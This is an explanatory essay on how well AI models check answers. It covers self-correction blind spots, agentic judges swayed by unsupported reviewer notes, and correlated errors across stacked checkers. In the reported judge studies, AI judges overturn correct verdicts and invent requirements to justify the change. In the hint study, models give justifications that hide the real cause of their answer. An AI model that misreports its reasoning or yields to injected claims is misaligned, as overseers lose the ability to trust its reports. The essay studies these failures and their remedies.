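*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) reports a similar test on language models. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. Tsui tested the same wrong answer in the user's turn and in the model's. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the wrong answer is 3. When the answer appeared in the user's message, the model replied that it was wrong and gave the right one. When it appeared at the start of the model's own reply, the model ended its turn without correcting the answer.

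Tsui measured how often each model reached the right final answer despite the planted error, and defined the self-correction blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − *P*(model) / *P*(user)

*P*(model) is the success rate when the error is in the model's own turn, and *P*(user) is the rate when it is in the user's message. The blind spot is 0 if the position makes no difference and 1 if the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The error is the same in both cases, so a model that corrects it in one position has the knowledge to correct it in the other.

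Across 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, the average blind spot was 64.5%. That is the relative drop in successful corrections, not the share of a model's errors that survive. The models saw three kinds of error:

| Source of the error | Corrected in the user's message | Corrected in the model's own turn | Own turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slips on trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
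| Mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into maths word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Real mistakes from model-written maths solutions | 62% | 20% | 50% |

In the simplest remedy, shown in the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These figures cover only answers that contained an error, so a developer would also need to test how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer.

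Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the median response contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. The median was 30 such words in one large collection of text from reasoning models and 170 in another. Models that learn mainly from polished answers see few examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake.

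To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Its success rate on the word problems rose from 2% to 36% when the error was in its own turn, but fell from 65% to 56% when the error was in the user's message. So the gap between the two rates narrowed partly because the model got worse at correcting the user.

Tsui also found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes an error in the model's turn from one in the user's. Moving the activity towards the "user" side raised the success rate on the same word problems from 2% to as much as 31%, without changing the text. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activity along this direction, so the word probably works in another way.

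Models that reason before answering had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn. Qwen3-14B recovered from errors in its own turn 12% of the time with reasoning off and 84% with reasoning on. Among commercial models, the average blind spot was 52.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The newest models in the study date from 2025. Many current models reason by default, so the effect is probably smaller in them, but that needs a direct test.

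The blind spot also matters less for errors that models make naturally. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message so that they appeared to be someone else's. The models then corrected only 4–11% of them. The planted errors mostly came from other sources, and a model's own errors may be harder for it to recognise because they reflect something it doesn't know.

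Tsui also didn't ask the models to review their own turn. They could correct the planted error only by contradicting what they had apparently just written, whereas they could respond to an error in the user's message in a new turn. Tsui notes that the experiment can't separate the influence of who seemed to have written the error from that of having a new turn. A developer who asks for a review in a new turn may therefore see a smaller effect. The developer can also show the answer to the same model in a new conversation, with no sign of who wrote it, which is impossible with a human mind.

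### False assessments and tool-using judges

Presenting an answer as someone else's removes one influence on the checker, but other text in the prompt can still affect the verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied how a false assessment from an earlier reviewer affects a checker. Their checkers were "agentic judges", models that can run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web to find out whether another AI agent has completed a task. These judges therefore don't have to rely on anyone else's account of the result.

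Four judges assessed about 980 tasks from five datasets, covering databases, files, web research, terminal commands and software fixes. Each judge assessed each task three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then added a short note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict. The note contained no evidence. Each judge assessed the task three more times, and Brown and colleagues counted how many right verdicts became wrong:

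| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Right verdicts overturned | Range across the five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 36–48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 6–48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 12–77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 3–27% |

Brown and colleagues summarise this as "up to 40%", which matches the average for Opus if each dataset counts equally. The 77% is an extreme case based on 47 database tasks.

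A judge's accuracy without the note was a poor predictor of how well it resisted the note. Opus was the most accurate without it, but if the note appeared only where it would mislead, Opus's accuracy would fall to 47%, the lowest of the four. Sonnet's would fall to 67%, the highest. Sonnet may have had an advantage, because models tend to favour their own output and it had also produced the work in the terminal and software datasets. None of the four judges is among the strongest current models.

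A false claim of failure can make a judge reject good work, and a false claim of success can make it accept bad work. The table gives the share of right verdicts that each kind of note overturned, with the four judges combined:

| Dataset | False claim of failure (good work rejected) | False claim of success (bad work accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
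| Terminal commands | 28% | 5% |
| Software fixes | 21% | 36% |

False claims of failure did more damage on four of the five datasets. The exception was the dataset of software fixes, where a false claim of success made the judges accept more than a third of the faulty fixes they had previously caught. Brown and colleagues suspect that the judges had difficulty dismissing passing tests the agent had already run. They also suggest that some of these well-known problems may have been in the models' training data.

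The effect depended on what the note said and where it appeared. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which of seven or nine kinds of error a failed attempt contained, and the note named all of them. Brown and colleagues measured what share of the kinds that Sonnet had originally left unmarked it now marked as present:

| What varied | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| What the note did | Stated that the errors were there: 46–65% | Asked the judge to check for them: 22–24% |
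| Who it came from | An expert: 80% | Another AI judge: 38% |
| How confident it was | Certain: 62% | Very tentative: 22% |
| Where it appeared | The judge's main instructions: 77% | A single turn at the end of the agent's record: 43% |

A developer who has to pass on an earlier reviewer's concern should therefore phrase it as something to check, though even weak wording can still mislead the checker. In the main test of right and wrong verdicts, a tentative remark from someone who admitted to barely looking overturned 11% of right verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the confident expert's note.

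### How the judges went wrong

To find out why the verdicts changed, Brown and colleagues had three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, compare each judge's record with and without the note. The models sorted the harmful changes into three groups:

- **Over-trust:** The judge investigates about as well as before and reaches the right conclusion, then gives the verdict in the note. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, and then failed the work because the expert had.
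- **Invented support:** The judge makes up a fact or requirement that justifies the change. One judge found that an agent had sorted every file correctly, but failed the work on the theory that a hidden test would look in a different folder.
- **Stopping early:** The judge searches less thoroughly and settles for the first sign that the note is right. An agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made its own tables with 12 rows. Without the note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. After a note claiming success, it looked only at the small tables and gave a score of 95.

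Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes in Sonnet and 75% in Opus (the paper gives the version as both 4.6 and 4.7). The two open models had a more even mix. Three people independently classified 97 of the harmful changes, all pass-or-fail verdicts on whether the task had succeeded. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invented support. The models' labels matched the human majority in 74% of these cases, but the models labeled 26 cases as invented support, compared with 9 for the human majority. Over-trust may therefore be more common than the models' labels indicate.

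These cases are better evidence of an override failure than the human experiments are. A person who remembers the group sizes may have only a vague sense of conflict, but the judge's output in the database example contained the right conclusion and the evidence for it, so the failure came in the step from the evidence to the verdict.

For both Claude judges, the note overturned more right verdicts when the judge had taken more turns to investigate (correlations of 0.23 for Sonnet and 0.21 for Opus). The correlations were negative for the open models, at −0.12 for Qwen and −0.27 for GPT-OSS. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder wouldn't fix the problem. They may be right, but the correlations are weak and nobody controlled how long the judges investigated. Difficult tasks may both take longer to check and leave more room for doubt. It is safer to conclude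 only that a judge can investigate for a long time and still return a verdict that doesn't follow from its investigation.

A developer also can't always detect the influence by reading the judge's reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one option. The models often switched to the hinted answer and wrote a justification that never mentioned the hint. This resembles the rationalization that Wason and Evans described, in which the stated reason didn't produce the choice.

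Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on the models' internal activity to detect when a hint would change the answer. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after it had read the full text. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. So the decision to follow a hint can be at least partly predictable before the reasoning that appears to lead to it. This method requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside users of commercial models don't usually have.

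### Reducing deference

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet:

- An instruction of one line warned that earlier assessments may be unreliable and told the judge to decide from the evidence.
- A short guide, based on the judge's past runs, told it to verify every requirement and ignore earlier verdicts.
- A checklist made the judge work out the requirements and cite something it had observed for each.
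- An audit, without tools, overturned a "fail" verdict that didn't cite a specific failure.

Each remedy has a possible cost, because the note also corrected some wrong verdicts. The last column below combines the two effects for 100 tasks, assuming that the judge would get 75 right without the note and that the note always contradicts it:

| Remedy | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Final verdicts that are right |
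|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
| Instruction | 5% | 12% | 74 |
| Guide | 8% | 13% | 72 |
| Audit | 16% | 29% | 70 |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% | 68 |

The instruction worked best and was very easy to add, but it removed more than half of the helpful corrections. It saves 13% of the judge's right verdicts and loses corrections to 18% of its wrong ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the instruction is worthwhile when the judge is right in more than about 58% of its disagreements with the earlier reviewer, so it would do more harm than good with a very reliable reviewer.

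The remedies may also work less well than these results suggest. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction and the guide knowing what kind of note the judge would face, and they tested the remedies only on Sonnet, the judge that the note misled least. The audit could not have prevented any false acceptances because it examined only "fail" verdicts.

Only some of the helpful corrections are worth keeping. Across the four judges, 33% of all helpful corrections came from a useful new check, 38% from reconsidering evidence the judge already had, and 29% from simply trusting a note that happened to be right. In one case with a new check, a website had blocked the judge from reading a list of films. After a note claimed that the agent had failed, the judge found an archived copy and confirmed that the agent had named a film that wasn't on the list. Ideally, a remedy would preserve corrections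 based on new checks and prevent the judge from changing its verdict without new evidence.

Thompson's two-response method suggests a way to do this, although none of the four remedies uses it. The judge could give a verdict before seeing the earlier assessment, then investigate again after reading it. If the second verdict differed, the system would accept the change only if the judge cited an observation it hadn't made the first time. This would require up to twice as much work.

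The second investigation should probably run in a new conversation that doesn't show the first verdict. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, the most effective hint was an answer the model had supposedly already given, which changed more answers than an expert's suggestion did. A judge that could see its first verdict might likewise stick to it.

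## When does the checker lack the knowledge to see the error?

Longer reasoning and a second investigation help only if the checker has the mindware to recognise the error. A puzzle about dice shows why extra care makes no difference to a checker that lacks it. A friend rolls two fair dice out of sight and, when asked whether at least one shows a six, says yes. What is the probability that both do?

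If you roll two dice and at least one is a six, the chance that both are sixes is one in 11. Two dice can land in 36 ways, 11 of them include at least one six, and only one of those 11 is a double six. Many people would be tempted to answer one in six, reasoning that one die is already a six and the other only has to match. Ontology's *When the judge shares the blind spot*, a company blog post, uses a version of this puzzle to argue that people and language models can fall for the same shortcut.

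Someone who has never learned to count the outcomes that fit the friend's reply will get one in six every time, however often they reread the question and redo the sum. Unlike in the bat-and-ball puzzle, nothing they know conflicts with the wrong answer, which puts them at the bottom of Stanovich's scale. They need to learn the counting rule, after which the problem takes a minute.

### Is checking easier than solving?

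A checker could manage with less knowledge than the generator if checking were always easier than solving. It is easier with factoring. Finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by trial division can take trying 23 primes, but confirming it takes one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can serve as a generator by testing one candidate after another, so the difference between the two jobs is the computation the search requires. No one knows whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search, which is the P versus NP problem.

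A flaw in a long argument could be in any step, and no single calculation can show whether the whole argument is sound, so the checker has to search the steps. In 1879, the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and other mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before one of them found the mistake.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) separate searching for possible errors from deciding whether a particular error is real and serious. They tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on proofs for research-level mathematics problems. Its AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors. The two scores come from different sets of items, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding the error.

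OSVerify, a system from Nie and colleagues, splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and asks a model to propose possible errors in each. A model then votes 16 times on every proposal. With false rejections held to 5%, the system rejected 58% of the invalid proofs, compared with 36% when the same model voted 16 times on the whole proof. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues set the thresholds on the same proofs they used for scoring.

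With stronger models, OSVerify found real mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, although the main conclusions held after revision. In another paper, it found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. So a capable checker that repeatedly misses an error may still have the knowledge to recognize it.

Checking a solution is sometimes harder than solving the problem. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models mathematics problems and flawed solutions that ended in the right answer. Some solutions lacked a step or relied on a premise missing from the question, and others had shuffled steps or circular reasoning. The models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. The share of flawed solutions they marked down ranged from 25% (OpenAI's o1) to 83% (Anthropic's Claude Fable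 5). The 195 people who took an easier version solved 81% of the problems and caught 75% of the flawed solutions.

Four open models often accepted flawed solutions after working out the answer and finding that it matched. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that each model had accepted and raised the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected 50–87% of them. Lack of mathematical knowledge explains little of this error, since the models could solve the problems. The error matters only when the reasoning has to be sound, so a developer who just needs the right number might be happy to accept these solutions.

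*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports a similar gap on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, where language models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. They accepted right answers more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they tended to miss small, local errors in otherwise correct solutions.

### Hard problems and false rejection

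The fullest study of how knowledge affects checking is *Variation in Verification*, in which Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both generators and checkers. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks:

| Field | Benchmarks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8 | 2,347 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 1,196 |
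| Reasoning in ordinary language | 3 | 901 |

Each model attempted each problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues then scored the problem's difficulty as the average success rate across *n* models:

*d*(*x*) = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the share of the first model's attempts at problem *x* that were right, *p*₂ is the same share for the second model, and so on, so a high score means an easy problem. For each problem, every checker judged eight answers from each generator, four right and four wrong where possible.

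As problems became harder, checkers rejected more of the right answers. The false acceptance rate showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues explain this by noting that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Suppose a checker did only that. If it solves a problem with probability *p*, and its own wrong answer matches the generator's wrong answer with probability *m*, then:

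false rejection rate = 1 − *p*

false acceptance rate = (1 − *p*) × *m*

| Checker's chance of solving the problem | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate if *m* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 80% | 8% |

A checker that gets the problem wrong will reject every right answer, but it will accept a wrong answer only if the generator made the same mistake, so missing knowledge mainly causes false rejections. When there are few possible answers, the checker can do worse than chance. If there are three options and the checker always picks a wrong one, it rejects all the right answers and accepts half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou and colleagues think this is why some checkers scored below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions.

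The explanation is only partly right. When another model examined GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, it found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of cases. The other rejections must have had some other cause, or the examining model missed the mistake. The checkers also accepted far more wrong answers than the formula predicts, so they can't have relied on comparing answers alone.

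Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each verdict also rejected more right answers on harder problems. Unlike the others, they accepted more wrong answers on those problems too.

### Strong generators and false acceptance

The generator's ability had a much larger effect on how many errors the checkers missed. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak generator, and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The same trend appeared in all three fields and for nearly every checker, including the two that reasoned at length.

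A strong generator usually fails only on hard problems, and that alone could have produced this result. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had made at least one error, and took one wrong answer from each generator per problem. Because the problems were the same for every generator, the difference must come from the wrong answers.

GPT-4.1 mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for three surface errors: contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or fact, and a missing final answer. It found fewer of these in wrong answers from stronger generators. A weak model might contradict itself halfway through, which a checker can notice without understanding the problem. But if a strong model overlooks one case early on and reasons consistently from there, the checker has to know that the case exists to catch the error. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that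 a plausible explanation makes judges more willing to accept a wrong answer.

The 83% may overstate the effect for unrelated models, because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share blind spots.

### What a stronger checker adds

Overall, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers, but the advantage depended on the difficulty. These comparisons in mathematics each set Qwen3-32B against another checker:

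| Difficulty score | Problems each checker could solve | Difference in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.3 (hard) | About 40% and 60% | Almost none |
| 0.4–0.5 (medium) | About 50% and 80% | About 5 points |
| 0.9–1.0 (easy) | Nearly all, for both | About 10 points |

On hard problems, both checkers scored about 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even the better one couldn't solve enough of these problems for its extra ability to help. On easy problems, both could find the answer, but one was clearly better at judging other models' attempts. A checker that can solve a problem can evidently still miss a subtle error in someone else's solution.

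Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and measured how much more often an answer was right after a checker had accepted it. The gains were consistently larger on mathematical and logical problems than on the other tests, which included common sense and factual knowledge. This would fit with missing knowledge being the obstacle, because a checker can redo a derivation but can't deduce a fact it never learned.

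Zhou and colleagues' models date from 2024 and 2025, and most checked without extended reasoning. The nearest 2026 equivalent is Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, who asked 11 models to judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had already marked. The table shows five of the models. The proving score is the percentage of undergraduate problems for which the model wrote a valid proof, and the last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to the error rates:

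| Checker | Proving score | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 53 | 26% | 22% | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54 | 29% | 22% | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47 | 51% | 6% | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21 | 61% | 5% | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59 | 62% | 4% | 1.5 | −1.1 |

The models were about equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. Their false acceptance rates were very different mainly because some models accepted proofs more readily than others. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nearly three times as many valid proofs as gpt-oss-120b but was barely better at judging proofs. GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, had a much lower *d*′ of about 0.8.

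Kong and colleagues found a similar split when models had to both write and check proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems. Better provers rejected more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). When GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof at its highest reasoning setting, it had nearly always treated a harmless omission or a choice of notation as a serious fault.

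A correct rejection didn't always mean that the checker had understood the error. When Kong and colleagues counted a rejection only if the model gave a sound reason for it, the average share of invalid proofs rejected fell by 12 percentage points.

These proofs were harder to judge than most because the researchers had removed those that another model found easy. More importantly, the study compared only checkers, so it doesn't show whether a stronger generator's errors are still the hardest to catch. It does show that 2026 models still miss many errors.

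The false acceptance rate also doesn't always rise when one strong model grades another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that human graders gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad 47.0%. GPT-5.4 gave them the same score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1% and Opus itself gave them 58.9%.

### Explicit criteria

A checker that lacks a rule may do better if the developer supplies it. For the dice puzzle, the developer could tell the checker to list every outcome that fits the friend's reply and count the double sixes. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that explicit criteria of this kind made models more accurate at checking.

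Criteria can also help a checker that has the knowledge but applies the wrong standard. A grader that rejects valid proofs over notation needs to be told which omissions matter. But when Sun and colleagues told models which flaws to penalise and gave them six graded examples, the models still passed many of the flawed solutions.

A checker also needs criteria, and someone has to write them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that checking is easy only once the criteria exist, and that writing them is closer to solving a problem than to checking an answer. If a model lists the acceptable answers but omits one, a reviewer sees no wrong entry to flag, and the checker then rejects a correct answer. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checks that 19 models wrote as programs. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 30–79% of valid work and accepted 4–21% of invalid work.

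When a checker works from criteria, the person or model that writes them needs the knowledge instead. This is worthwhile when the same rule applies to thousands of answers, but not when every problem needs its own.

### When the answer key is wrong

The generator may know more than the people who wrote the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Experts supplied the solutions, and the researchers turned the answers into numbers that a program could compare and a model couldn't easily guess.

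At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. A check against the original answer key would have wrongly rejected all of those answers.

The researchers found the errors because Astra's answers differed from the key. If both had contained the same mistake, the answer would have passed without a second look, though such a match is unlikely with answers this specific.

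Faulty keys matter more as generators improve. Suppose that a key is wrong on 2% of problems, and compare two generators that each answer 1,000 of them:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 980 |
| Right answers that the key marks wrong | 14 | About 20 |
| Real errors | 300 | 20 |
| Share of apparent errors that are really right | About 4% | About half |

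A checker that accepts a right answer will seem to have made a mistake if the grader wrongly rejected that answer. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 127 answers, out of 997, that a strict automatic grader had rejected. One of the researchers examined 40 of the 127 and found that GPT-5.5 had wrongly accepted only 10. In 18 cases the answer was right but the grader had failed to read or match it, and in 6 the reference answer was defective.

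Faulty answer keys may also have inflated Zhou and colleagues' figure of 83%. They measured false acceptance on problems where every generator had apparently made an error. Problems with faulty keys easily meet that condition because the key marks right answers as errors. On these problems, a strong generator's "errors" are more likely than a weaker one's to be right answers, which a good checker should accept. Faulty keys could explain some of the rise from 32%, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

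### The gap between generator and checker

If a developer upgrades the generator and keeps the same checker, more errors can get through even though the generator makes fewer. Suppose the old generator made 300 errors in 1,000 answers and the new one makes 150. At the rates for Qwen2.5-72B, the checker passes 32% of the old errors, or 96, and 83% of the new ones, or about 125. The upgrade reduces the number of missed errors only if the new generator makes fewer than about 116 errors. Real rates will differ, but the old rate is far too low for the new generator in this example, so the developer should measure the false acceptance rate again on the new generator's wrong answers.

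The gap in problem-solving ability is a useful warning but not a precise forecast. A checker far weaker than the generator can still catch a contradiction, and an equally strong one can miss an overlooked case. What matters is whether the error leaves a sign that the checker can recognise. A developer can test this by asking the checker to solve the problem alone, then showing it the specific error and asking whether it is real:

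| Solves the problem? | Recognises the error when shown it? | Likely reason for the miss | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It didn't find the error | Checking smaller parts |
| Yes | No | It doesn't count this as an error | Explicit criteria |
| No | Yes | It can judge the error but not find it | A separate search for errors |
| No | No | It lacks the knowledge | The missing rule, or a better checker |

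The test should include correct answers paired with false claims of error, because a checker that agrees with every such claim would seem to have knowledge it lacks. Brown and colleagues' judges often adopted a false assessment just because a note stated it confidently.

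## How much does a second checker add?

A developer who can't find a better checker can add another one and accept an answer only if both pass it. If each checker passes 30% of wrong answers, 9% will get past both, provided that an error that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the share that gets past both is usually higher.

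### Independent checks

Suppose that a share *p*₀ of the generator's answers are right, that right answers pass every check, and that each check has a false acceptance rate of *α*. If the checks are independent, a share *α*ᵏ of the wrong answers passes *k* of them. The reliability of the answers that all *k* checks accept is the share of those answers that are right:

*r*ₖ = *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)*α*ᵏ)

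*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the effect of checking in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Each independent check multiplies the odds by *β*/*α*, where *β* is the share of right answers it accepts and *α* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If *β* is 1 and *α* is 0.3, each check multiplies the odds by about 3.3. A generator that is right half the time starts with odds of 1 to 1. Two checks raise them to about 11 to 1, so 91.7% of the accepted answers are right, and five raise them to about 400 to 1.

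### Why later checks catch less

Some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the generator's errors get past a check 10% of the time and the other half get past it 50% of the time, for an average of 30%. Out of 100 wrong answers, the first check misses 5 of the easy errors and 25 of the hard ones. A second check with the same miss rates then misses 0.5 of the easy errors and 12.5 of the hard ones, which leaves 13 wrong answers. If every error had a 30% chance of getting past each check, 9 would remain. The second check misses 43% of the errors it receives because the first check removed most of the easy ones.

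Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, builds this selection effect into the formula. Each error has its own *α*, and the checks are independent only once that *α* is fixed. The share of wrong answers that pass *k* checks is then the average of *α*ᵏ over all the errors, written E[*α*ᵏ]:

*r*ₖ = *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)E[*α*ᵏ])

When some errors are harder to catch than others, the average of *α*ᵏ is larger than the average *α* raised to the power *k*, for two or more checks. Multiplying the average miss rates therefore underestimates the share of errors that get past all *k* checks.

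How much too optimistic depends on the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

*ρ* = Var(*α*) / (*ᾱ*(1 − *ᾱ*))

Here *ᾱ* is the average of *α* and Var(*α*) is its variance. The correlation is 0 if all errors are equally hard to catch and 1 if each error is either always missed or always caught.

Han works through a case where *p*₀ is 0.5, *ᾱ* is 0.3 and *ρ* is 0.3. For two checks, those numbers are enough:

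E[*α*²] = *ᾱ*² + *ρᾱ*(1 − *ᾱ*) = 0.09 + 0.063 = 0.153

*r*₂ = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.153) = 86.7%

For more checks, the result also depends on how *α* is spread between 0 and 1. Han assumes a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities in that range. The table applies the formula to 1,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong:

| Checks | Wrong answers left if independent | Wrong answers left if correlated | Reliability if independent | Reliability if correlated |
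|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 77 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 14 | 48 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | Almost none | 9 | Over 99.99% | 98.2% |

The first check misses 30% of errors. The second misses 51% of the errors that reach it, the third 62% and the fifth 74%. A developer who tested only one check and assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the share of errors that get past all five by a factor of 20.

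These figures illustrate the theory and are not measurements. Han tested the method only on simulated data, and a real checker could have a higher or lower correlation.

### Errors that always pass

The beta distribution in that example contains no errors that are certain to pass, so enough checks would eventually remove almost all of them. But some errors may be true blind spots, which the checker accepts every time. If a tenth of the generator's errors are like this, E[*α*ᵏ] can never fall below 0.1, and with *p*₀ at 0.5 the reliability can never exceed:

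0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90.9%

Any number of such checks can multiply the starting odds by at most 10. Two independent checks with an *α* of 0.3 would multiply them by slightly more than 10.

A better generator raises the limit on the share of accepted answers that are right. If 90% of its answers are right and a tenth of its errors always pass, the limit is 98.9%. But a better generator's errors tend to be harder to catch. If half of them always passed, the limit would be 94.7%, and only a different kind of check could raise it.

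### Estimating the correlation

A developer can estimate the correlation by running a checker twice on errors that are already known:

1. Collect wrong answers from the generator that the checker will face. Another model's errors could give a misleading result.
2. Run the checker twice on each one, with enough randomness for the verdicts to vary.
3. Record *m*₁, the share of all verdicts that accept, and *m*₂, the share of errors that pass both times.

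The estimate is then:

*ρ* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / (*m*₁(1 − *m*₁))

Suppose that a developer collects two verdicts on each of 200 known errors, and that 120 of the 400 verdicts accept, so *m*₁ is 0.3. If the verdicts were independent and every error equally hard, about 18 errors would be accepted twice. If 31 are, *m*₂ is 0.155 and the correlation between the two verdicts is about 0.31.

Han simulated 4,000 errors with a true correlation of 0.30. Two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave nearly exact estimates. With eight verdicts per error, the fitted model predicted 95.4% reliability after five checks, and the true value was 95.3%.

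The ceiling is much harder to measure. Han compared one simulation in which a tenth of errors always passed with another in which the same tenth passed 97% of the time. The first has a ceiling of 90.9% and the second has none, but their results looked nearly identical after five verdicts per error and clearly differed only after 50. A small test can therefore show that extra checks will help less than expected without showing where the improvement stops.

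### When more checks do harm

So far, right answers have always passed. In practice, each extra check is another chance to reject one, and the formula becomes:

*r*ₖ = *p*₀E[*β*ᵏ] / (*p*₀E[*β*ᵏ] + (1 − *p*₀)E[*α*ᵏ])

Han keeps the same errors as before but gives right answers an average acceptance rate of 67%, which also varies from answer to answer. Starting again with 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the formula gives:

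| Checks | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 231 | 77 | 75.1% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 28 | 9 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five checks and then falls. An extra check helps only if it accepts the remaining right answers more often than the remaining wrong ones. The fifth check accepts 75.0% of the remaining right answers and 74.2% of the remaining wrong ones. The sixth accepts 76.5% and 77.7%, so it slightly lowers reliability.

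This happens because, in the example, the errors that almost always pass outnumber the right answers that do. A single test would not reveal the problem, since the first check accepts right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones. Even at the peak, the system has rejected 82% of its right answers, so most developers would stop well before five checks.

Letting the generator keep trying until an answer passes doesn't restore the lost reliability unless later attempts are better than earlier ones, because the formula describes whichever answer finally passes. Han suggests instead that false rejections only add time when the generator can retry this way.

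### How often models make the same mistake

Han's theory depends on how strongly errors are correlated, and several studies have measured this across different models. The largest is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, who used two public collections of multiple-choice answers. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option:

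| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

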